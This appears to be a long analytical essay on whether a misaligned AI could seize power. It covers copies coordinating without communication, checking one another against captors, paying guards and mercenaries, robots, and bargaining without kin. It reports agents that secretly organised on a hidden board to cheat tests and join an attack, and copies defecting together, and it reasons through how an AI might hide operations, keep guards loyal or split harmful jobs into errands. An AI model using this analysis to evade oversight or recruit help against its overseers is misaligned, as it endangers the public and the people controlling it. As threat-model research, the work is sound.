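*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 16 language models and 301 people. The participants answered 12 open questions, such as "name a city" or "name a colour". One group only had to give a valid answer, a second was rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and a third was rewarded for giving a different answer from the partner. The researchers asked each model each question 50 times under each instruction, with no shared memory between runs, and calculated how often two answers agreed.

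| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies were far better than people at giving matching answers and far worse at giving different ones. Both results follow from a model's tendency to favour certain answers. If a model gives its possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, two copies agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …. That sum is large when one answer is much more likely than the rest and small when the probabilities are spread evenly. Copies that chose evenly among the 26 letters of the alphabet would agree only about 4% of the time. Copies that always gave the same answer would succeed every time the aim was to match and fail every time it was to differ.

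A 72% rate of agreement between two copies is also less useful to a large conspiracy than to a pair. If 83% of copies choose one answer and 17% choose another, two copies agree about 72% of the time, but ten copies all agree only about 16% of the time. This matters if a single copy acting at the wrong moment would expose the rest.

Telling the models that their partner was a copy made little difference. Ballestero and colleagues found that agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matching task and fell by 2 points in the differing task, and neither change was statistically significant. The models reasoned more about their copies but didn't get much better at using that knowledge, although models that don't reason step by step did improve at differing. The models tested were from 2025, and current ones may do better.

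More reasoning may not help models coordinate. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had used with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the main group of models stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham ones. The researchers also varied how much two of the models reasoned. More reasoning brought no clear benefit and sometimes made coordination worse.

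One of these models, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on the list. That rule would work for copies that saw the same list, but Aharon and colleagues shuffled the options, so the first one was not always the same answer. Deployed copies would constantly have this difficulty, because each sees its own version of events.

To seize power, copies would also need to divide up the work. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied this with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and they didn't know how many were in the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

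Agents that behave identically do badly in this game. If ten agents always make the same guess, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 63. They also tend to overshoot, because when every agent raises its guess by one, the total rises by ten. Some agents have to change their guesses while the others keep theirs, and they have no way to agree on which ones should change.

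Riedl ran 200 groups of agents under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with an occupation and a personality. In the third, each had a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Only the groups in the third condition developed stable, complementary roles that served the goal, but overall success in the games did not differ significantly between the conditions.

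Copies that can talk to each other can coordinate much more easily, because they can number themselves and divide up the jobs. Without private messages, they may still be able to coordinate through a public signal. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. But fixing prices made money for every agent, so it did not require loyalty.

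### Telling a true copy from a false one

A conspirator who receives a message from a friend can check who sent it by asking about something only the two of them know. This works badly between copies of an AI. If police seize a server and run the copy on it, that copy will write in the same style as the others and know the same facts from training, so it can answer the question too.

The copies could use *digital signatures* instead. Each copy keeps a secret number, called a key, and uses it to mark its messages in a way that others can check but cannot forge. This very reliably shows that a message came from someone with the key. But the key has to be stored with the copy's records, where whoever takes over the machine may find it. A valid signature also doesn't show that the sender still has the same goals, just as the real signatures on the Pilsen pledge didn't show that the signers would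 stay loyal.

An AI has ways to check on its copies that Wallenstein lacked with his deputies. One copy can send another its complete records, and the second can rerun the decisions to see whether it would have made the same ones. Copies can also compare short fingerprints of their weights files, since altering a file changes its fingerprint. However, these checks are only as reliable as the machine that reports the results, and a captor who controls that machine can send false records and the original file's fingerprint.

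Some current models are poor at judging whom to believe, even without a sophisticated captor. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions about things it couldn't see, such as which route to take. It relied on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar, but nobody had warned it that a scout might lie. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% correct while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

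Agents can also trust a lone colleague too little. The same researchers divided facts among groups of four agents so that the evidence they all shared favoured the wrong choice. To choose correctly, each agent had to report what only it knew, and the others had to take it seriously. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 17–36% for the other models, though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A network of copies could therefore accept a captor's lies and dismiss a true warning from the one copy that had noticed the lies.

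### Large teams and hidden aims

By the autumn of 2026, developers were running teams of AI agents far larger than those in the experiments. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The successful group had roughly 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The group used about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly 270 per agent. The two million hijacked devices in Anthropic's earlier estimate, running a far weaker model, would need about a month to produce that much text.

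Copies find it hard to divide labour on their own, and staff supplied much of the coordination here. They told some groups to prove the conjecture and others to disprove it, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later they collected the most useful findings and passed them between groups. When a related problem was solved, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to this one.

Anthropic's teams had less help with the mathematics. In August, Claude agents produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The November article *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes the team as dozens of agents under one researcher. According to Anthropic's technical account, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked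 one another's and proved them. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents later did the same job in 30 hours, and more than 1,000 built a prototype operating system in eight days.

These results make it hard to argue that thousands of copies would get in each other's way. But a mathematical proof depends less on a team's loyalty than most projects do. A proof checker tests every step regardless of who wrote it, so a careless or dishonest agent can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted. Wallenstein had no comparable way to check his officers.

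A shared hidden aim is also different from an assigned task. The agents on these projects were given a written goal, could discuss it openly, and were offered no reward for abandoning it. Models that sincerely wanted to help and models that were secretly biding their time would both have had reason to do the work well, so their good teamwork doesn't show which kind they were.

If a hidden aim did come from training, the copies would already have it in their weights and would not need to be recruited. That would be a large advantage over human plotters such as Wallenstein, who had to sound out his officers and risked exposure each time. But each copy would still have to infer that the others had the aim too and considered the moment right. The experiments on silent coordination suggest that models in 2025 would have found this difficult.

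OpenAI's agents have already cooperated without permission on a large scale. In the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work independently. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They formed a hierarchy, and around 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days examining the incident at OpenAI, also describes the board as unsanctioned.

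Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that some agents justified carrying on by noting that their peers were doing the same. As of late August, he knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. A human conspiracy of 1,200 would probably have had informers, although nobody was offering these agents a reward for informing. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI believes that training them to work under other agents had made them more deferential.

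Even so, the group's aim throughout was to get the answers to its tests. That aim grew out of the assigned task, and the group hid the board to achieve it. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves against their operators' wishes over several days, but it isn't evidence that they shared a lasting goal that would have united them in a different setting. The great majority of the agents never joined, though many of them presumably never found the board, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused.

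### Flaws that every copy shares

Agents that think alike also make the same mistakes. Anthropic describes a run in which 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a project the same name. In another, agents that shared a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million requests, and it accepted 117. Each agent had taken a step that might have worked if few others had done the same.

Copies of one AI can also be disloyal all at once. In a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. Wallenstein's officers, by contrast, changed sides at different times.

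Anderson distinguishes this kind of correlated failure from a plot in which agents wait for a signal. Many agents may turn on their operators at once, without having planned it, because each has met the same misleading document or temptation. He is concerned with the danger to people, and recommends that developers use models from a different family to monitor an AI, since a model of the same kind might go wrong in the same circumstances. A misaligned AI that used some of its copies to audit the others would have the same problem.

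Correlation is partly an advantage, though, for an AI trying to keep a secret. Suppose an offer, such as a promise of lenient treatment, has a 1% chance of persuading any one conspirator to inform. If 100 human conspirators decide independently, the chance that at least one informs is 63%. If 100 copies all respond alike, the chance is 1%, but if one informs, they all do.

The advantage shrinks if the opponent can keep trying. An opponent with 500 different offers, each with an independent 1% chance of working on the copies, has a better than 99% chance of finding one that works. Trying this on people would be foolish, because the first few failures would alert the whole conspiracy. But an opponent facing an AI can make the offers in private to a copy that is cut off from the rest. The developer of a closed model doesn't need to capture a copy, since it already has the weights. Once an argument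 or a trick question works on that copy, the developer can use it on all the others.

This would not always succeed, because the isolated copy and the ones at large have different contexts. A promise that sways a copy in a laboratory may fail with one that has spent three months running a company with other copies advising it. A careful AI might vary its copies' instructions and memories for this reason. But the more the copies differ, the less sure it can be that they still want the same thing or will recognise the same moment to act.

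Different models would protect the AI against shared flaws better than copies would. But in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, different models were worse than copies at matching each other's answers. A different model would also have no particular reason to share the AI's hidden aim. The AI would have to find out what that model wanted and keep offering more of it than anyone else did, as Wallenstein had to do with his colonels.

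## Hired soldiers and the cost of having no body

An armed force strong enough to protect the person paying for it is also strong enough to rob or replace him, a problem Wallenstein had with his colonels. Copies of an AI may or may not be loyal to one another, but none of them has a body, so an AI that wanted soldiers would have to hire people or use machines.

Francesco Sforza turned on Milan after the city hired him to defend it. He was a *condottiere*, a captain who hired out his own troops to the Italian states under contract. He had fought both for and against Milan's duke, Filippo Maria Visconti, whose daughter he married in 1441. When the duke died in 1447 without a legitimate son, the citizens set up a republic and hired Sforza to fight Venice. He crushed the Venetian army at Caravaggio in September 1448. The next month, Venice agreed to help him become duke, and he turned his army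 on Milan. Venice later made peace with the republic without him, but Sforza kept blockading the city until its people were starving. In February 1450, they let him in.

Niccolò Machiavelli used the story in *The Prince*, written around 1513, to argue that no ruler should rely on mercenaries. He thought a small wage would never make a man willing to die for his employer. An unskilled captain would lose the war, and a skilled one would want power for himself and might take it from the ruler who paid him.

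Historians think Machiavelli exaggerated the failings of mercenaries. He wanted Florence to rely on a citizen militia, which he had helped to organise, and he made mercenary warfare sound like a farce. He wrote that only one man died at the battle of Anghiari in 1440, after falling off his horse. Other evidence points to at least dozens of deaths, and perhaps as many as 900. Michael Mallett's *Mercenaries and Their Masters* (1974) describes how Venice and Milan gave their captains longer contracts, kept them on in peacetime and rewarded them with estates. Bartolomeo Colleoni switched between the two states several times when he was younger, but he commanded Venice's army from 1455 until his death in 1475 and left the republic a large part of his fortune.

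Sforza was also an unusual mercenary. He had a claim to Milan through his wife, and his employer was a new, divided republic that was short of money. His victory at Caravaggio made his job less secure, because Milan would have had little reason to keep paying him once it was at peace with Venice.

### When hired soldiers stay loyal

A simple model explains why Colleoni stayed and Sforza didn't. Suppose an employer pays a company of soldiers w a year, and δ is the chance that the job lasts another year. The soldiers can expect w this year, δw next year, δ²w the year after, and so on, which adds up to w/(1−δ). If they betray the employer, they have a chance p of winning a prize worth V, and they lose the job either way. They stay as long as

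w/(1−δ) ≥ pV.

Suppose the soldiers earn $10 million a year, and a betrayal has a 15% chance of winning a prize worth $500 million. Betrayal is then worth $75 million on average. If δ is 0.9, the soldiers expect the job to last ten years, so loyalty is worth $100 million and they stay. If δ is 0.8, they expect it to last five years, so loyalty is worth $50 million and they defect.

The model leaves out what happens to soldiers whose betrayal fails. If failure costs them the equivalent of $30 million, perhaps because the employer has them killed, betrayal is worth $75 million − 0.85 × $30 million = $49.5 million. They would then barely stay loyal, even at δ = 0.8. But w should include only the pay they could not earn elsewhere. If another employer offers half as much, loyalty that was worth $100 million is worth only $50 million.

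### An AI as the employer

An AI has no household to support, so it could spend whatever it does not need for compute on wages. But its soldiers would be working for an illegal employer, so part of their pay would only compensate them for the risk of prison. Historical employers could also offer land, which an AI would not have at first. The Duke of Milan, for example, gave Sforza the city of Cremona as a dowry.

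An AI employer could raise or lower δ. The soldiers would not have to worry that it might die of fever and leave them to an heir who hated them, but they would have to worry about a police raid, a frozen bank account or a newer model that made it obsolete. If they expected the AI to last only two years on average, δ would be 0.5, and pay of $10 million a year would be worth $20 million to them. The AI would have to pay $37.5 million a year to match the $75 million they could get by betraying it.

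An AI could use many copies of itself to make a successful robbery less likely. Venice sent civilian officials with its hired armies to watch the captains, and an AI could assign a copy to watch every soldier's camera feed and messages. It could split its soldiers into small groups that did not know about one another, although this would also make it harder for them to fight an enemy together. It could keep a backup elsewhere and protect its accounts with keys that no guard has. But if the guards decided to take the chips anyway, the AI could rely only on other guards to stop them.

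A guard can betray an AI more easily by calling the police than by robbing it. The call takes little effort and is very likely to work. Suppose he earns $150,000 a year and δ is 0.9, so that he expects $1.5 million in total. A $2 million reward that he is 90% sure of collecting is worth $1.8 million to him. Governments have paid far larger rewards. In 2003 the United States paid $30 million to an informant, reportedly the man sheltering Saddam Hussein's two sons, for leading its soldiers to them.

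An AI could avoid this by not telling its guards whom they work for. They would have little reason to suspect there was anything to report. That might work for guarding a warehouse, but men who have to fight the police will want to know why.

The prize, V, may be smaller than it was for Sforza, who could become duke of Milan. A guard can't take an AI's place, but he can seize its hardware. At $25,000 each, 10,000 chips would be worth $250 million before any discount for being stolen. He might also threaten to cut the power unless he is paid a ransom, though this would be less effective if the AI had copies elsewhere. The wages needed to keep soldiers loyal rise in proportion to the prize. Rearranging the condition gives w ≥ (1−δ)pV, so with δ = 0.9 and p = 0.15 the AI must pay its soldiers at least 1.5% of the prize every year. With δ = 0.5 it must pay at least 7.5%.

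An outside enemy can sometimes make it cheaper to keep soldiers loyal. An army strong enough to protect a state may also be strong enough to threaten it, a problem political scientists call the "guardianship dilemma". McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, use a formal model to argue that the usual reasoning about this problem is flawed. An army that overthrows its government must then defeat the enemy the government was facing, so a stronger enemy makes a coup less attractive. In the example above, if the soldiers had only an even chance of keeping what they seized, betrayal would be worth $37.5 million instead of $75 million, and they would stay even at δ = 0.8.

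McMahon and Slantchev's effect works only if the enemy would be just as hostile to the rebels as to the ruler they betrayed. Venice was willing to help Sforza, and the emperor gave Wallenstein's killers land. An AI's most dangerous enemy would probably be a state, which would have good reason to pardon and reward guards who handed over the machines. As that state grew stronger, betrayal would become more attractive. The AI would benefit from the effect mainly against enemies who wouldn't offer the guards a deal, such as a gang that wanted to steal the chips from whoever held them.

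### The work that needs hands

Copies of an AI could do most of the work of a general's staff, but much less of the work of his army.

| Task | What copies can do | What needs a body |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and accounts | Nearly all of it | Appearing in person where a bank or court insists |
| Recruitment | Find people, interview them by message or voice, pay them | Meeting recruits who refuse to deal with a stranger online |
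| Guarding | Watch cameras and raise the alarm | Stopping an intruder |
| Fighting | Choose targets, steer drones | Arming and launching drones, holding ground |
| Running chips | Find faults, order parts | Replacing parts, repairing the cooling |
| Power | Monitor supply, buy electricity or fuel | Repairing lines and transformers, delivering fuel |

Repairs are a bigger problem for a large operation than for a small one. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips. It traced 148 to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. At that rate, a fleet of 40 chips would have three or four such faults a year, and a fleet of 10,000 would have two or three a day. A restart fixes some of them, but the larger fleet would still need technicians on site.

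The easiest way for an AI to get guards and technicians is to rent space in an ordinary data centre. The staff work for the company that owns the building, so they don't have to be loyal to the AI. The guards will protect its chips from thieves as reliably as they protect any other customer's. But they will also let in police who have a warrant, and the AI cannot ask them to refuse.

Even an AI with its own loyal guards would depend on equipment outside the site they guard. In April 2013, unknown gunmen shot out 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, in less than 20 minutes, and the repairs took almost a month. A government can cut the supply without an attack by ordering the electricity company to do it.

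### Karnofsky's reply about bodies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could be dangerous without bodies. He says we should worry if a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and that a large population of AIs should worry us for the same reason. The AIs could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money from research and trading.

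His argument works even if AIs are not much cleverer than people, as long as there are a great many of them. He assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing power that trained it could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

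Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the servers if the AIs' intentions became obvious. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a site where they could safely run servers, build equipment and make plans. To get one, they could recruit human allies with threats, lies or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would rent the servers and buy the property in their own names, so the authorities would find it hard to notice anything wrong. The AIs might also defend a site themselves if they already operated a lot of military equipment, or make a deal with a government. Eventually the headquarters would have enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

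Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies is the part of his argument that applies least to an AI that has only money. Those copies would run on hardware belonging to the AI's developer and its customers, and they would help a misaligned AI only if they shared its aims and could act on them without the owners noticing. An AI that had to pay for its own hardware would begin with far fewer copies. Karnofsky also considers a world with few AIs, where one hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself and recruits a few people. That is much closer to the position of an AI with a fortune and no state. From outside, the operation might look like a small group renting servers for a trading business.

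His step about human allies is plausible for work that looks legal, since somebody will sign a lease for a company he has never visited if the pay is good. It is less plausible for people who know what they are protecting, because the loyalty condition applies to them and they can go to the police. A promise of good treatment after the AI wins would give them more reason to stay loyal, but only if they expect it to win and keep its word.

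Defending the headquarters is harder still. In 1993 the FBI besieged an armed religious group near Waco, Texas, and cut off its electricity. The group held out for 51 days before the siege ended in a fire that killed most of them. Computers can't run without electricity for even a minute. A site with 10,000 H100s would use about 15 megawatts, counting cooling. Generating that much power on site takes roughly 90,000 litres of diesel a day, or about three road tankers, which a besieging army would not let through. Forty chips would need under 400 litres a day. So a siege would be far more dangerous to a headquarters large enough to challenge a state than to a small one that only kept the AI running.

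The small countries that deter attack have populations, recognised borders and often allies. A headquarters with none of these would need weapons frightening enough to deter attack on their own, such as the biological weapons Karnofsky mentions, and it would have to survive until it had them. Buying conventional arms instead would make the headquarters easier to notice.

A deal with a government is the most plausible way for an AI to get a protected site. A state that wanted the AI's services could provide soldiers, power stations and a border that other states are reluctant to cross. But the AI would then rely on guards that somebody else pays, and it could lose their protection, as Jacques Coeur lost royal protection when the king decided to take his money.

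### AI agents that hire people

AI agents can already hire people for physical work. RentAHuman, an online marketplace for this purpose, opened in February 2026. An agent can post a task through the site's software interface, and the site holds the payment until someone has done the job. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles and lists inspecting a shop and collecting a package as example tasks.

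Most of the employers still seem to be human. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks and found that 99 had come through software channels. People can use those channels too, so AIs acting on their own could have posted far fewer. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) studied 779 listings that were on the site or a much smaller competitor at the end of May. Only 72 labeled the employer as an agent or bot, and nobody had checked the labels. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

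The workers often don't know which kind of employer they have. In the February sample, the site labelled 300 of the 303 employers as human, including all 99 that had used software channels. Many workers may not care. One listing offered €9, without giving a reason, for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Pérez Colomé reports that somebody did it.

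The tasks are small and cheap. The median pay in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample was $25 per worker, and the typical listing drew 29 applications. About half of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample needed someone to act in the physical world, and 37% asked for a photograph as proof, which a worker might be able to fake with an image generator. Both samples come from one new market, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns against generalising from the early RentAHuman figures until researchers have repeated the work elsewhere.

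*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains all the physical abilities a human has, such as driving, moving objects and dealing with others face to face. This holds for single errands, which need very little loyalty because the worker never has anything worth stealing and gets paid only at the end. An AI could divide a harmful job into errands that each look innocent, which is why *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for screening systems that recognise dangerous combinations. Guarding a building is hard to divide this way, because a guard is useful only if the AI can trust him with the building.

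Mehta and Deshkumar found that some requests on the site were already abusive, with listings for fake accounts, impersonation and help getting around security checks. Seven simple screening rules would have caught 52 suspicious listings with only one false alarm, but the site had no such rules. A marketplace can therefore fix part of this weakness, although an AI could then move its recruiting to private messages.

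People commit serious crimes for employers they have met only online. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held equipment for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had taken the job from a contact on the messaging app Telegram who was working for Prigozhin's old company, Wagner. The contact later complained that Earl had gone ahead without approval and said he would not be paid. Police soon caught the group, and a court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison. An AI could have recruited him in the same way, and it would probably have had the same trouble controlling him. It could replace such recruits for as long as new ones kept answering its messages. Recruits like these can burn down a warehouse, but Sforza needed an army that would stay outside Milan for more than a year.

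### How far robots could replace them

Robots would let an AI do physical work without hiring people, who have private interests of their own. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot running the model took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them on trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a 96% success rate in this pilot.

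That is impressive for a factory, but a longer job would need a higher success rate or very good recovery from mistakes. A robot that completed each of 20 steps 96% of the time and could not correct errors would finish the whole job only 44% of the time. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. The model also runs on cloud servers, so commands arrive with a delay and whoever controls the servers can stop the robot. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) had already released a smaller model that runs on the robot itself and adapts to a new body with a few hours of data. It is available only to selected partners, but a stolen copy would not need Google's servers.

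General-purpose models have also become much better at controlling robots, though they are still clumsy. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) found that the models of the time mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves. None could get a simulated humanoid to stand up. Real-time control would have needed about 83 commands a second, and the models managed one every few seconds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could direct a robot arm without a specialised model in between, but it still paused for seconds between movements (Understanding Robots, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

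The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine newer models in November. Each wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid, while a separate program kept it balanced. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. All nine models could steer the robot through a warehouse perfectly, but Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put five dishes in the rack in total. An AI could therefore use robots to patrol a corridor well before it could use them to replace a faulty chip.

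Longer jobs are even harder. Robots' Last Exam, another simulated test in November, gave nine models 16 complete jobs in places such as cafés, laboratories and warehouses. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of them with two free-floating grippers. No model finished any with a realistic robot body, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*.

However, better software around a model can quickly improve how well it controls robots. In another experiment Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With improved controls, it succeeded in ten out of ten attempts instead of five, and the average cost of the AI fell from $164 to under $13 per attempt, which is still expensive for such a simple task.

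Fighting may not require humanoid robots. Drones have done much of the killing in Ukraine, and an AI could steer one without hands. People still have to build the drones, fit the explosives, change the batteries and carry them to the launch site. An AI with drones could fight with fewer soldiers, but each remaining soldier would handle more of its weapons.

An AI might also try to take over other people's robots. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot connected to the internet, although delays and unreliable control still limit them. Epoch AI notes that most industrial robots in use today either follow a fixed script or have a human operator. A hijacked welding robot would therefore be of little use as a guard, and its owner could disconnect it.

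Even the prospect of better robots could make human guards less loyal. If guards expect an AI to replace them with robots after n years, loyalty is worth w(1−δⁿ)/(1−δ) to them. With the original pay of $10 million a year and δ = 0.9, guards who expected robots in five years would value loyalty at about $41 million, well below the $75 million they could expect from betrayal. They would stay loyal only if they thought the robots were at least 14 years away. The AI could offer them pensions, but they would have to believe that it would keep paying people it no longer needed.

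## Bargaining with people without kin or a shared future

Guards who expect an AI to replace them with robots have to decide whether it would keep paying their pensions. Rich families faced the same doubt whenever they asked for help in return for a later favour. Relatives often helped them overcome it, but an AI has no relatives.

### The Medici's in-laws and business partners

In 1434 the banker Cosimo de' Medici returned from exile and took control of Florence. His supporters were no richer than his opponents, a looser group that historians call the oligarchs. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, put the median family fortune at about 20,900 florins among the Medici's supporters and 21,100 among the oligarchs.

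They looked for the difference in the families' relationships. Using a book by the historian Dale Kent, they coded nine types of tie, including marriages, partnerships, bank jobs and loans, among 92 of the city's 215 leading families. They then grouped families that had similar marriage and business ties to outsiders, and checked which side each group had taken.

The Medici's supporters formed a star-shaped network, with nearly all their ties running to the Medici and very few to one another. The Medici's in-laws had typically married into only two other leading families, compared with four to seven for the in-laws of the main oligarchs. Among the families that could reach the rest of the elite only through the Medici, 93% joined the Medici party.

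The Medici also kept two groups of supporters apart. They married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with newer families in their own quarter, which accounted for 59% of their economic ties but only 14% of their marriages. The old families looked down on the new ones and seldom met them, so the two groups were unlikely to combine against the Medici.

This helped the Medici in September 1434, while Cosimo was still in Venice. Rinaldo Albizzi, the leading oligarch, called on his allies to seize the city hall by force, but only some of them came. They consulted one another, and while Albizzi tried to get more men, others drifted away. The oligarchs had relatives on every side and several families that could claim to lead. The Medici's supporters turned out at once to defend the government, and Albizzi's side gave up without a battle.

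The network may not fully explain the Medici's support. Some families may have married into the Medici because they already agreed with them, and Kent's book covers active partisans better than neutral families. Padgett and Ansell reply that fathers arranged marriages mainly for status and did business mainly for money, though they don't rule out political motives.

They also argue that Cosimo did not plan any of this. After a workers' revolt in 1378, the oligarchs married among themselves. That left some old families isolated, and the Medici were among the few who would marry into them. Cosimo seems to have realized only late how he could use these ties. His grandson Lorenzo was more deliberate. Of twelve marriages between old families that Lorenzo's secretary recorded, eleven joined different quarters of the city, and Lorenzo sometimes supplied the dowry himself.

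An AI could not buy such a position quickly, since the marriages in the data took place over forty years. But it might get the star shape without trying. A thousand contractors who each deal with an AI in private, and have never heard of one another, are more isolated than the Medici's followers were. However, the Medici could offer an ambitious new family a way into the elite that it could hardly get elsewhere, while an AI would mostly offer money, which its contractors can get from other people.

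### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survive because a Cairo synagogue kept old papers in a storeroom, the Geniza. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could sell them and lie about the price.

The economist Avner Greif has argued since 1989 that the traders solved this problem as a community. An agent who cheated one merchant could expect the others to hear of it and refuse to hire him. According to Klein's summary of the theory in *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?* (2008), the traders relied on close social ties, repeated dealings and careful records, with no state to enforce their bargains.

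A boycott works by reducing what a cheat can earn elsewhere, and those outside earnings are also part of the loyalty condition for hired soldiers. Suppose an agent earns 100 dinars a year and expects the work to last ten years. If he cheats his merchant and finds another who pays 80, he loses 200 dinars over the ten years. If every merchant turns him away and he has to work as a clerk for 30, he loses 700. A merchant can therefore trust him with goods worth nearly 700 dinars instead of nearly 200.

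A trader about to retire has little future business to lose, so he might be tempted to cheat on his last deal. According to Greif, even he had a reason to be honest, because his sons inherited his place in the community and would suffer for his dishonesty.

Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They say that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders had a network of trusted associates that helped with enforcement. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that the courts played only a marginal part in long-distance trade, and that his critics repeatedly cited legal cases unrelated to it. Both sides accept that some traders relied on reputation, and they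 disagree mainly about how large and organised the group was and how much the courts mattered.

An AI would have trouble under either account. If Greif is right, it needs a community that will vouch for it and punish those who cheat it. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, it needs a court, but it could sue only through a front person it would have to trust.

### Substitutes for relatives

Relatives and communities did several jobs at once, and an AI may be able to replace some of them.

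| What a partner wants | Who or what provided it | What an AI could offer |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether a stranger is reliable | Letters, gossip, a word from an in-law | A record of kept bargains |
| A way to punish cheating | A boycott, or disgrace for the family | A deposit it would lose |
| Someone to honour the debt in twenty years | A son with the same name and business | The same AI, or a copy with its records |
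| A reason to believe a large promise | A marriage, a hostage, a friend's guarantee | Payment in advance |

The AI has no kin to keep its promises later, so its best option is to keep them itself, as long as a partner believes that its developers won't retire it. Copies of the AI are much less useful as guarantors, because anyone who doubts one copy has the same reason to doubt the others.

When Florence exiled Donato Acciaiuoli in the 1390s, his friends put up 20,000 florins as security for his good behaviour, about as much as a typical partisan family owned a generation later. An AI has no friends who would risk a fortune to guarantee its behaviour, but it could put up its own money. If cheating would gain it $1 million and its partner had a 50% chance of proving it, a $2 million deposit, forfeited on proof, would cancel the expected gain.

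In an *escrow* arrangement, a third party holds the deposit until both sides have done what they agreed, as RentAHuman does for small tasks. An AI avoiding banks and lawyers could use a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds digital money and releases it automatically when set conditions are met. The program can easily check whether a payment has arrived or a file matches the one ordered, but it needs a person or a sensor to report whether a guard stayed at his post. A false report could make it release or withhold the money wrongly.

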